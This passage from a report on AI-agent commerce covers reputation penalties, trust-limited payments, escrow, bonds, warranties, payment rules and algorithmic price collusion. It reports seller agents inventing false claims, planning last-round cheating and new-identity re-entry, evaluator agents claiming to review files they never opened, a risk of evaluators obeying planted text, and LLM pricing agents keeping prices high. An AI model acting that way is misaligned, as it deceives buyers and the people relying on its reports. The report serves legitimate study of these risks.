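where r is the seller's current reputation, D is its complaint rate, τ is the rate the operator forgives, and c sets the overall severity. The number λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations. The researchers assume that buyers check trusted sellers less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints.

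In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 5% of buyers would lose nothing. If 20% of buyers complained and c were 1, a seller with a perfect reputation would lose 0.58 and one with a reputation of 0.5 would lose 0.35.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under three established rating methods and 91% under a penalty with no forgiveness. The new rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), though all four are old.

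The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers invented. They became more honest only when, after a seller's score fell, the researchers also added a note to its prompt telling it to watch its reputation and reconsider what it had done. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the commercial ones. A marketplace operator doesn't normally control a seller's prompt, and a rogue provider has no reason to install the note. The comparison of penalty rules used sellers that had the note, so those results may overstate how well the penalty works against determined cheats.

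The method needs no knowledge of any particular product, but it works only if cheated buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues show that the penalty collapses when the two rates are too close. For a credence service, they may be almost the same. If the data cleaner deletes the records of 300 real customers and the buyer never finds out, the buyer won't complain about it and the cleaner won't be penalized for it.

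The operator must also estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints, which the researchers infer from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This works as long as near-honest sellers are the largest group. The researchers leave colluding sellers to future work and assume that a seller can't escape a ruined score by opening a new account. If new identities are cheap, the heaviest penalty the formula can impose is worth no more than F.

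### A limit on payments to untrusted accounts

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money can be at risk with untrusted accounts, however good their ratings look. In its network, each account extends a certain amount of trust to others. A buyer can pay a provider only if one or more chains of accounts linking them together have enough unused trust to cover the payment.

Suppose honest accounts have extended a total of $200 of trust to accounts that one rogue provider controls. The provider can then have at most five unresolved $40 jobs from honest buyers at once. If it creates 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, the limit is still $200, because every payment from an honest buyer has to cross one of the same trust links between honest accounts and the provider's accounts.

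Each payment reserves trust along its route until the buyer gives feedback. Praise releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to provider worth the amount paid. A complaint permanently removes the reserved trust. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the system releases the trust without adding a link.

A new provider can buy its first link from an account that the system assumes to be honest. The fee is non-refundable and equals the trust the provider receives, so a new identity costs money. A rogue that paid $40 for enough trust to sell one $40 job would make $39 from the fraud and lose $1 after the fee. An honest newcomer would need three jobs to earn back the same fee.

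Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, and the amount at risk never exceeded it. Two simpler rules, which let payments grow with the number or value of good reviews, authorised 10,000 times as much. The result follows from the mathematics of the network, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If buyers don't notice a bad file before the deadline, the system restores the trust and the provider can cheat again. If they mistakenly praise the file, the limit rises. A provider could also do ten honest $40 jobs for different buyers, gain $400 more trust, and then cheat on as many jobs as the new limit allows. AgentValve would limit the damage from a record built for fraud, but the fraud could still be profitable.

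Buyers can also cheat by complaining about good work to destroy the trust between honest accounts. The system caps this damage in proportion to what the malicious buyer has paid honest providers. With routes of at most six links, for instance, a buyer who has paid them $40 could destroy no more than $200 of trust.

For now, the system would also block many honest purchases. A trust network built from about six months of Ethereum transactions had 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. Only 50 of 100 sample payments went through on it, even with the most generous limits on routes. Nearly all went through on artificial networks with six links per account, so the problem might shrink as a market grows. But the network needs honest trade to grow, and the system would block half of that trade at the start.

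The transaction fees for approving a common payment are between 4 and 21 cents. That is little on a $40 cleaning job, but the x402 payments Jin and colleagues found averaged only 5.5 cents.

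## Escrow, bonds, inspection and verified identity

A bad rating does little to deter a provider that plans to change its name. Escrow and bonds put money at risk on the current sale, and the provider can't recover that money by changing its name. If a buyer pays $40 to have a dataset cleaned, escrow keeps the money from the provider until someone accepts the work. A bond is a deposit of the provider's own money, which it forfeits if someone catches it cheating.

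### An escrowed job from funding to payment

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrowed jobs on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A smart contract, which is a program running on the blockchain, holds the money. The standard was still a draft in November 2026. The cleaning job would run like this:

1. The buyer agent creates the job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. It can name the provider now or after collecting bids.
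2. The two sides agree on $40, and the buyer agent pays it into the contract. From then on, the buyer cannot withdraw the money on its own.
3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves or rejects the work. Approval pays the provider, minus any fees, while rejection refunds the buyer.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a full refund to the buyer.

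Neither side can appeal the evaluator's decision. The buyer no longer has to trust the provider to deliver, but both sides have to trust the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and they recommend relying on reputation or a stake when the job is expensive.

If the evaluator never responds, an honest provider that submitted on time loses its $40. However, the sample code published with the standard can give the evaluator a reason to approve, because it lets an operator pay the evaluator a percentage of the price on approval but nothing on rejection. With a 5% fee, the evaluator would earn $2 for passing the file. Developers testing an evaluator service reported on the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that they had switched to a fixed fee per evaluation. They were not yet asking evaluators for a stake.

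### Who judges the work

The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator. This is cheap, but the buyer can then reject a perfect file, keep a copy and take back the $40. An independent evaluator avoids that conflict of interest, and there are several ways to provide one.

| Method | What it can catch in the cleaning job | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Reshuffled rows, bad dates, obvious duplicates | Checks only what someone thought to write down | Close to nothing per job |
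| AI evaluator | Also unclear documentation or suspicious deletions | May misjudge the file or obey text planted in it | Perhaps a few cents |
| Human arbitrator | Also disputed deletions, given time and access to other records | Slow, and can be inconsistent | About $10 for 20 minutes at $30 an hour |
| Random inspection | Whatever the inspector can catch, on the jobs it checks | Misses every job it skips | A fraction of the cost of checking every job |

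An automatic test is the best choice where one exists. ERC-8183 lets a smart contract act as evaluator, and the contract could release the money when it receives a cryptographic proof or a set of agreed signals. An AI evaluator can handle vaguer terms, but the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have reviewed files they never opened, and an evaluator could do the same. CryptoSlate found no settled standard for verifying outcomes in agent commerce.

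Operators can also leave inspection to whoever suspects a problem. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes systems built on the principle that results will be correct if exposing an error costs less than committing it. This works for leftover duplicates but works badly for wrongly deleted customer records, because wrongful deletions are much harder to prove.

A dishonest provider can also bribe the evaluator. Cheating on the cleaning job earns $24 more than honest work, so a provider planning a fraud could offer up to $24. Once it has submitted a bad file, it would pay up to the $40 price plus its bond to avoid rejection. A larger bond therefore makes a larger bribe worthwhile, and it also lets a corrupt evaluator extort more from an honest provider by threatening to reject good work.

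A proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would require evaluators to deposit a stake and wait through a warm-up period before they can work. Jobs would be assigned partly at random, which stops a buyer from choosing a friend as evaluator. To deter bribery, the stake must be large enough that a corrupt evaluator expects to lose more than it gains. If the operator exposes one bribed decision in five, the stake must exceed $120 per job to outweigh a $24 bribe. But someone has to judge the evaluator before taking its stake, and that judge could also be corrupt. The proposal also gives more jobs to evaluators with larger stakes, so an evaluator with 30% of the total stake would make about 30% of the decisions.

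World Chain, a blockchain that verifies its users are human, adopted ERC-8183 in March 2026. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, a job there can restrict the buyer and evaluator roles to verified humans. This makes it harder for one person to pose as many evaluators, but it doesn't prevent a verified evaluator from taking a bribe.

### How large the bond has to be

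The bond needed to deter fraud depends on how well the evaluator separates good work from bad. Let P be the price, c the cost of honest work and k the cost of a fake. The evaluator catches a fraud with probability q and wrongly fails honest work with probability f. A provider whose work fails loses both the payment and its bond, B. Its average profit is then

honest work: (1 − f) × P − f × B − c

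cheating: (1 − q) × P − q × B − k

Honesty is at least as profitable when (q − f) × (P + B) is at least c − k. If q is greater than f, that means

B ≥ (c − k)/(q − f) − P

For the cleaning job, P is $40, c is $25 and k is $1.

| Fraud caught (q) | Honest work wrongly failed (f) | Smallest bond | Honest provider's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | $0 | $15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $8 | $15 |
| 0.2 | 0 | $80 | $15 |
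| 0.5 | 0.1 | $20 | $9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $200 | −$9 |

Escrow reduces the required bond by the full price of the job, because a provider caught cheating loses the payment as well as the bond. When the evaluator catches half of all frauds, an $8 bond is enough with escrow, but the bond would have to be $48 if the provider kept the $40 payment. When the evaluator catches 60%, the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter fraud without a bond.

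In the last row, the bond is large enough to deter fraud but also drives honest providers out. When the evaluator wrongly fails one honest job in ten, it has to catch at least 26% of frauds for honest work to break even under the smallest bond that deters fraud. No bond helps if the evaluator fails honest and fraudulent work equally often.

The formula also assumes a single kind of fraud, but a real provider can choose the one that is hardest to catch, so a bond set for an easily caught fraud can leave a subtler one profitable. If the evaluator spots reshuffled rows 95% of the time, the operator needs no bond to deter that fraud. But suppose the provider does the basic clean, which costs $10, instead of the full one, and the evaluator notices only 10% of the time. The provider saves $15, so the bond would have to be 15/0.1 − 40, or $110.

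Bonds can partly replace inspection. If an infallible inspection costs $10, checking every job requires no bond. Checking one job in five lowers the average cost to $2 per job but requires an $80 bond, and checking one in 20 lowers it to 50 cents but requires a $440 bond. This works only if the provider can't predict which jobs the operator will check. In BazaarBench, a hypothetical inspection that never failed removed nearly all the extra profit from cheating, and a bond can do the same with fewer checks.

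### What a bond costs a small honest seller

A bond ties up cash, so a provider with $400 to spare can take on only five jobs at a time if each requires an $80 bond, whereas a large firm can take hundreds. The interest is small if the evaluator decides quickly. At 20% a year, borrowing $80 for a week costs about 31 cents. A dispute that freezes the money for months is a more serious problem.

Mistaken rejections are worse. An honest provider that fails an evaluation loses its $20 bond and the $25 it spent on the work, which together equal the profit from three successful jobs. With a 10% error rate, it has a 65% chance of at least one mistaken rejection over ten jobs. A big seller can treat this as a running cost, but a newcomer that is wrongly rejected twice in its first week may have to close.

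An operator could ask established providers for smaller bonds, but that would reward those that build a good record in order to exploit it. The operator also has to set a bond for each open job, because a flat deposit such as Agoragentic's $5 per seller would come to 50 cents a job for a provider with ten jobs under way.

The operator must also decide who gets a forfeited bond. If the buyer gets it, a buyer that wins a false complaint on a $40 job with an $80 bond keeps the clean dataset, gets its $40 back and collects another $80. If the operator keeps the bond, it has a reason to make false findings of fraud. One compromise is to pay the buyer only for its proven loss and charge a fee for failed complaints.

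### Warranties tested on people and on agents

A truth warrant is a voluntary bond in which a seller stakes money on a specific claim about a product. A buyer who finds the claim false can challenge it and collect the stake. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on truth warrants with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales, and conclude that staked claims limit deception. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same four researchers, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

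Half the participants bought from a market that had only ratings, and half from one that also had warrants. Each played up to seven rounds with seven automated sellers and could buy up to three products a round. A good product was worth 14 to the buyer and cost the seller 6, while a bad one was worth 6 and cost 2. Sellers advertised every product as good and charged 10 without a warrant or 12 with one. On each sale, an honest seller earned 4 without a warrant and 6 with one. A cheat earned 8 without a warrant, but only 2 if it offered one and lost the stake of 8.

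In the warrant market, products with a warrant sold 0.31 more units per round than those without, and made their first sale 3.3 rounds sooner. But products without a warrant did worse there than products in the ratings-only market. The published regressions imply that products with a warrant sold only about 0.12 more units per round than products in the ratings-only market, and made their first sale about 1.8 rounds sooner. Much of the benefit therefore came at the expense of sellers without a warrant. The paper's claim that warrants are nearly twice as effective as ratings is based on comparing having a warrant with a one-unit change in a rating measure, and the two are not obviously comparable.

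Buyers gained less overall in the warrant market, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers attribute this to the 20% higher price of warranted goods, which buyers had to pay out of the same budget. Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake, and lost the challenge fee. These challenges always failed because the program that ruled on them had access to each product's true quality, but a fallible evaluator would have upheld some of them.

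The automated sellers followed scripts, such as always cheating or cheating after two honest rounds. The working paper is therefore better evidence that buyers will pay for a warranty than that warranties make sellers honest. According to the paper, false advertising fell, but a note in the draft marks this result as still needing statistical testing.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, describe the sellers in the 2025 conference study as language models, so the conference version may have differed from the working paper. In their own simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled every buyer and seller, and sellers could choose whether to cheat. An honest seller earned $4 on a good product and $1 on a bad one, but could earn $6 by passing off a bad product as good. A warrant put $8 at stake, so a successful challenge turned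 the $6 profit into a $2 loss. A challenge cost the buyer $1. With these payoffs, selling a good product honestly is at least as profitable as falsely warranting a bad one if buyers challenge at least a quarter of the false claims.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 357 | 462 |
| Purchases of falsely advertised goods | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
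| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

The share of fraudulent sales fell from about 13% to 3%. The researchers also asked sellers about their plans. In the ratings-only market, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it, and 63% of answers about re-entry revealed a plan to return under a new identity. A seller with a warrant still loses its stake if it cheats in the last round or under a new name.

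Lei and colleagues then sent sellers messages about higher platform fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, false sales averaged zero under the fee messages and one under the debt messages. Under the price-war messages they averaged 8.0, close to the 9.8 without warrants. The researchers suggest that warrants become less effective when competition reduces profits. But the platform fixed all the prices, so the price war existed only in the messages and did not reduce sellers' actual profits.

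These results come from five runs per condition with one model from 2024. Buyers always learned the true quality after buying, and every justified challenge succeeded, so the experiment provides little evidence about credence services. A stake can also help a cheat, because a warranty may make a false claim more credible, at least until someone challenges it, as the American Enterprise Institute points out.

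### Finding the owner behind an agent

An operator can also require each provider to prove which person or company owns it, and can then ban a dishonest owner along with all of its agents. To return, the owner would have to set up another company or register under someone else's name, which costs more than the fraction of a cent needed to create an unverified identity. The buyer would also know whom to sue after a large fraud, though a lawsuit would rarely be worth the expense over a loss of $40.

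GLEIF (2026), the foundation that runs a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, argues that existing law can assign responsibility for what agents do, but that practical proof of who gave an agent its authority is missing. GLEIF would benefit if agents had to carry its codes. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) asks whether a central body should require agents to have an identity, much as existing rules make financial firms check their customers.

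Amazon and Taobao verify company registrations, according to the truth-warrants working paper, yet dishonest sellers still get in, sometimes with several accounts. Stricter checks would stop more of them but also turn away honest sellers with little time or paperwork. Verifying a company's registration also doesn't prevent it from returning a worthless file.

Identity checks are more useful when the operator publishes the results in a merchant directory, where a buyer agent can look up a payment address before it pays. The copied Russell & Bromley shops would have failed this check. ERC-8183 can enforce the check through a hook, an optional add-on program that blocks a payment unless the provider is on an approved list. The buyer chooses the hook and must trust its author and whoever maintains the list.

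### Why payment checks focus on the buyer

Card companies have recently put much of their effort into a different problem, checking whether the agent has permission to spend. A spending mandate records what the principal allowed the agent to buy. American Express published one design on 13 October 2026, described in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The system records the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum price, and the customer approves them. It then issues an identifier and a token, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential that replaces the real card number. The card issuer can use these to check that the purchase matches what the customer approved. The system had no live users when American Express announced it.

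A mandate to spend up to $40 with a named data cleaner would stop the agent from paying $60 or paying someone else, but it wouldn't stop the cleaner from reshuffling the rows.

Visa's rules have the same emphasis. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, companies that let agents pay must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce spending limits and keep records. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026), a Mastercard executive lists what a merchant needs to know, all of which concerns the buyer's side: whether the agent is legitimate, whether the customer authorised it, what it may do, and whether it stayed within those limits.

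This imbalance has practical causes. A payment company can check a signature and a spending limit just before a payment goes through, but the quality of the work becomes clear only later, if at all. Merchants also want protection from customers who deny having authorised an agent. Checks made in advance can confirm that a seller is a real business but not that it will do a particular job, so buyers still need an evaluator, a bond or a refund.

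### What the banks warned about

On 22 September 2026, ASB, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents. The banks warned that criminals could impersonate merchants as well as agents, and that responsibility for losses was unclear, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). They also complained that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved, which matters when one purchase involves a model developer, an agent platform, a marketplace and a provider.

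The banks also said that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. The banks plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction. They have a commercial interest in warning customers against rival payment methods, but some methods do offer weaker protection.

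Banks haven't agreed on how to respond to agents that use customers' cards. By November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that customers had given their card details to, while Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup cards worked with agents if customers enabled this, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Agents were still making few card purchases.

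### Who bears the loss

Under US rules, the answer depends on how the agent paid and what went wrong. The first three rows of the table follow Mondaq's summary, and the last reflects how x402 payments work.

| Payment | The agent spends more than its principal intended | The provider delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank account | Usually the consumer, having given the agent the credentials | Usually the consumer, because the rule covers unauthorised transfers |
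| Consumer's credit card | Often the consumer, if the agent appeared to have authority | Usually the merchant, after a successful dispute |
| Business payment order or wire | Usually the business, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | Usually the business, unless its contract gets the money back |
| Stablecoin through x402 | The wallet's owner | The buyer, unless the seller refunds it or the money was in escrow |

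Credit cards give consumers the strongest protection against a rogue provider, because the law lets them dispute services not delivered as agreed. The firm in the cleaning example cannot assume that these consumer rules apply to a business. Its refund may depend on its contract with the card company or the marketplace.

Mondaq considers it fairly clear how liability is split between customers and their banks, but not between a customer and the company whose agent exceeded its instructions. In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood also finds no definitive rule for mistaken purchases by agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports the same gap for British retailers.

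American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error. The promise covers only registered agents that send the customer's approved instructions, and the company has yet to release the full terms. Customers must first try to return the purchase where possible, and the company may refuse claims that rest on subjective wishes such as "best". An instruction such as "remove all duplicate customers" would be easier to enforce than "clean this up nicely".

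Reversible payment also exposes honest providers to friendly fraud, in which a customer receives what it ordered and disputes the charge anyway. A shop may get its coat back, but a data cleaner can't tell whether the customer kept a copy of the file. If one customer in ten wins a false dispute, the provider loses an average of $4 on each $40 job. Disputes are already common among human shoppers. Visa processed 106 million in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Maruccia's *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*. Many were presumably justified.

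Irreversible payment protects the provider from false disputes but leaves the buyer with the risk of fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission advises shoppers to prefer credit cards and to avoid sellers that accept only cryptocurrency or wire transfers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. That warning sign helps little in a market built on x402, where honest sellers also ask for stablecoins. A buyer agent there has to arrange escrow before it pays.

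## How pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

Escrow, bonds and refunds protect a buyer from bad work, but not from paying $40 for a perfect file that would have cost $30 if the sellers had competed. Sellers can keep the price at $40 without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion and analyse it as a repeated pricing game.

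### The repeated pricing game

Suppose buyers need ten datasets cleaned each month and will pay up to $40 for each. Cleaning a dataset costs a provider $25. Two providers set their prices at the start of the month, and all the buyers go to the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The monopoly price, which maximizes the providers' combined profit, is $40. At that price they earn a profit of $150 a month, or $75 each.

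The competitive price in this market is $25, because at any higher shared price a provider gains by charging slightly less and taking all ten jobs. The competitive price can be $30 when the services differ a little and some buyers will pay more for the provider they prefer.

If both providers keep charging $40, each earns $75 a month, which is worth $75/(1 − δ) in total at a monthly discount factor of δ. A provider that drops its price to $39.99 earns almost $150 that month, but its rival can respond by cutting its own price to $25 and keeping it there, so that neither makes a profit again. Staying at $40 is therefore at least as profitable as undercutting when δ is 0.5 or more.

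For n identical sellers that share a monthly monopoly profit of M, the condition is

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, about 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Extra sellers make collusion harder because they shrink each seller's share of the profit but not the reward for undercutting. With five sellers, each earns $30 a month but could take $150 by undercutting the others.

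The threat also depends on rivals noticing the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the probability of detection, ρ, to the model. Its formula implies that two identical sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ) to keep prices high. That minimum is 0.5 if the rival always notices a cut and 0.67 if it notices half the time.

Software can easily meet these conditions. A monthly discount factor of 0.9 is high enough for ten sellers. If pricing agents can respond within a day, a seller that undercuts gets only one day of extra sales, and the equivalent daily factor is about 0.9965, which in theory is high enough for 285 sellers. But the condition only shows that a high price can last once every seller expects undercutting to be punished. The competitive price is also stable, however patient the sellers are, and the condition doesn't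 determine which of the two prices a given set of pricing agents will reach.

### The profit index

Researchers often report results on a profit index, which is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose two providers each do five cleaning jobs a month, and the competitive price is $30 and the monopoly price $40. Each provider earns $25 a month at the competitive price and $75 at the monopoly price. At $37, each earns $60, so the index is (60 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 0.7. A price index uses the same formula with prices in place of earnings.

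Most of the experiments below use one simulated market, in which two sellers each have costs of $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Some buyers leave as prices rise, so the price index and the profit index can diverge. If both sellers charge $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price, their profit index is already 0.91. At $2.31, it drops to 0.14 because too many buyers leave, so a very high price can be a mistake that hurts sellers as well as buyers.

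### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed in this market that simple learning programs can reach high prices by themselves. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the price it chose, using the profit it earned and the discounted value of its best next price. It tries many prices at random early on and later relies on the table.

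Nobody told these programs to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. The practical objection was that the programs learn very slowly, and few firms could experiment on customers for as long as the training takes. When Keppo and colleagues trained similar programs, they treated training as complete only once the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

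Language models can set plausible prices without that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion.

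The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first also included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", while the second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first prompt consistently said yes when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the reminder in the second prompt changed the agents' emphasis rather than their knowledge. A seller could easily write the first prompt without intending to raise prices.

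Fish and colleagues argue that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, they rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on a product that costs the seller $1. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The plans therefore influenced prices, but 4 cents is only about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price.

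### Different sellers and more sellers

The main GPT-4 experiment paired identical agents, but real sellers differ. Keppo and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and considered prices settled once they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The prompts set a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones, for whom only the current round's profit counted.

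| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient agent and a trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
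| The same, but the program keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

Differences between agents in patience or data cut the price increase by more than half. An agent that couldn't see its rival's prices couldn't detect a price cut, and in the run the researchers describe in detail, its rival exploited this by undercutting it. Q-learning programs kept changing their prices in ways the language-model agent couldn't predict or influence. Differences in model size had little effect on the final price, because the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow.

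The figures for three, four and five sellers understate the problem because Keppo and colleagues compared them with the competitive price for two sellers, which is higher than the competitive price for a larger group. The same demand equations give competitive prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. The three agents had reached the full monopoly price for their market. Adding sellers brought prices much closer to the competitive level, but did not eliminate the gap.

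The five agents' written reasoning suggests that they failed to settle because they had become unsure what the others would do and were afraid of being undercut. Their discount factor of 0.95 was well above the 0.8 that five identical sellers would need, so the patience condition doesn't explain the failure.

The condition also doesn't explain the 10% increase with one impatient agent. The threat of a later price war doesn't deter an agent that values only the current round, so collusion should have collapsed completely. The patient agent may have raised its price first, since a seller can charge more when its rival does.

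Keppo and colleagues also ran five repetitions per condition with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Differences in patience or data again lowered prices below the level that two patient agents reached, but the prices were very different. Two patient agents averaged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Two impatient agents averaged $1.05, barely above cost, although they would have earned more at $1.47. One patient and one impatient agent averaged $2.00. Buyers were better off at $2.00 than at $2.31, but so were the sellers, whose profit index would rise from 0.14 to about 0.96 if both charged the average price. Whether a difference between sellers "breaks" collusion can therefore depend on whether collusion is measured by prices or profits.

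### Whether rivals punish a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to lower its price for one round, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63, a rival that matches the whole cut also charges $1.63 in the next round.

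Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, because its own best price falls when its rival gets cheaper. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the cut was unprofitable. The table shows some of their results. The last three rows are for a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained by rewarding profitable choices and then paired with a copy of itself.

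| Pricing agent | Profit index | Share of the cut its rival followed | Did a cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.86 | 130% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 101% | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.18 | 23% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.21 | 9% | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against its own copy | 0.10 | 0% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0% | Yes |
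| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercut it | 0.96 | 100% | No |

The last two pairs look identical from outside, since both charge about twice their cost and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against a copying rival, each agent had learned that price cuts were pointless because its training rival always matched them. Its new rival doesn't match them, so a 10% cut would gain it about 39% of one round's competitive profit, but it never tries one.

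In the pair trained against an undercutting rival, each agent fully matched the other's price cuts, and a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money. Even this punishment was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its high price, and two of those four did so only narrowly. None of the language models learned by itself to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because they hardly ever tried one.

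In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine untrained language-model agents that punished a price cut. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their findings of high prices also hold with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter and varied widely, and prices in two were still drifting down when they ended, so the disagreement may be due to the small number of runs.

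Their audit does weaken one part of the earlier case for punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent with the first prompt charged about 1 cent less after its rival's price had fallen by 10 cents. A seller with no interest in punishing anyone would be expected to charge 3 or 4 cents less. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, about 2 cents, in gpt-oss-20b agents told to consider only the current round. The agents' written responses are no better as evidence, since open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of them but never retaliated.

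Another of Tran and Yu's tests multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched from dollars to dimes. Changing the units should not affect how profitable a cartel is, so the price index should have stayed the same. It changed for six of the seven open-model agents they tested, and Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. These agents were reacting to the size of the numbers in their prompts as well as to the market.

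### What each agent can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with different information. Two Gemini 3 Flash agents that saw a full record of the last 100 rounds, including their rival's prices, charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price index. When the researchers made both changes and had the agents choose a mix of prices only once every 50 rounds, the index fell to 0.13. Each figure is an average of five runs that varied widely.

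The next test used a harsher market in which every buyer went to the cheapest seller. The product cost sellers 10 cents, and buyers would pay up to 36. Agents with full records still kept prices so high that buyers got only 15% of the available gains. When the agents had summaries instead, couldn't see rivals' prices and made decisions less often, buyers got 95%.

Two different agents paired in that market kept prices high with no sign of punishment. One had the full record and charged 36 cents in each of the last 100 rounds. The other had a summary but could also see its rival's prices. It charged the same price two-thirds of the time and 1.3 cents less in the remaining rounds, when it took every sale. This gave it 66% of the profit overall. The first agent never responded to the undercutting, and together they still earned 98% of the monopoly profit.

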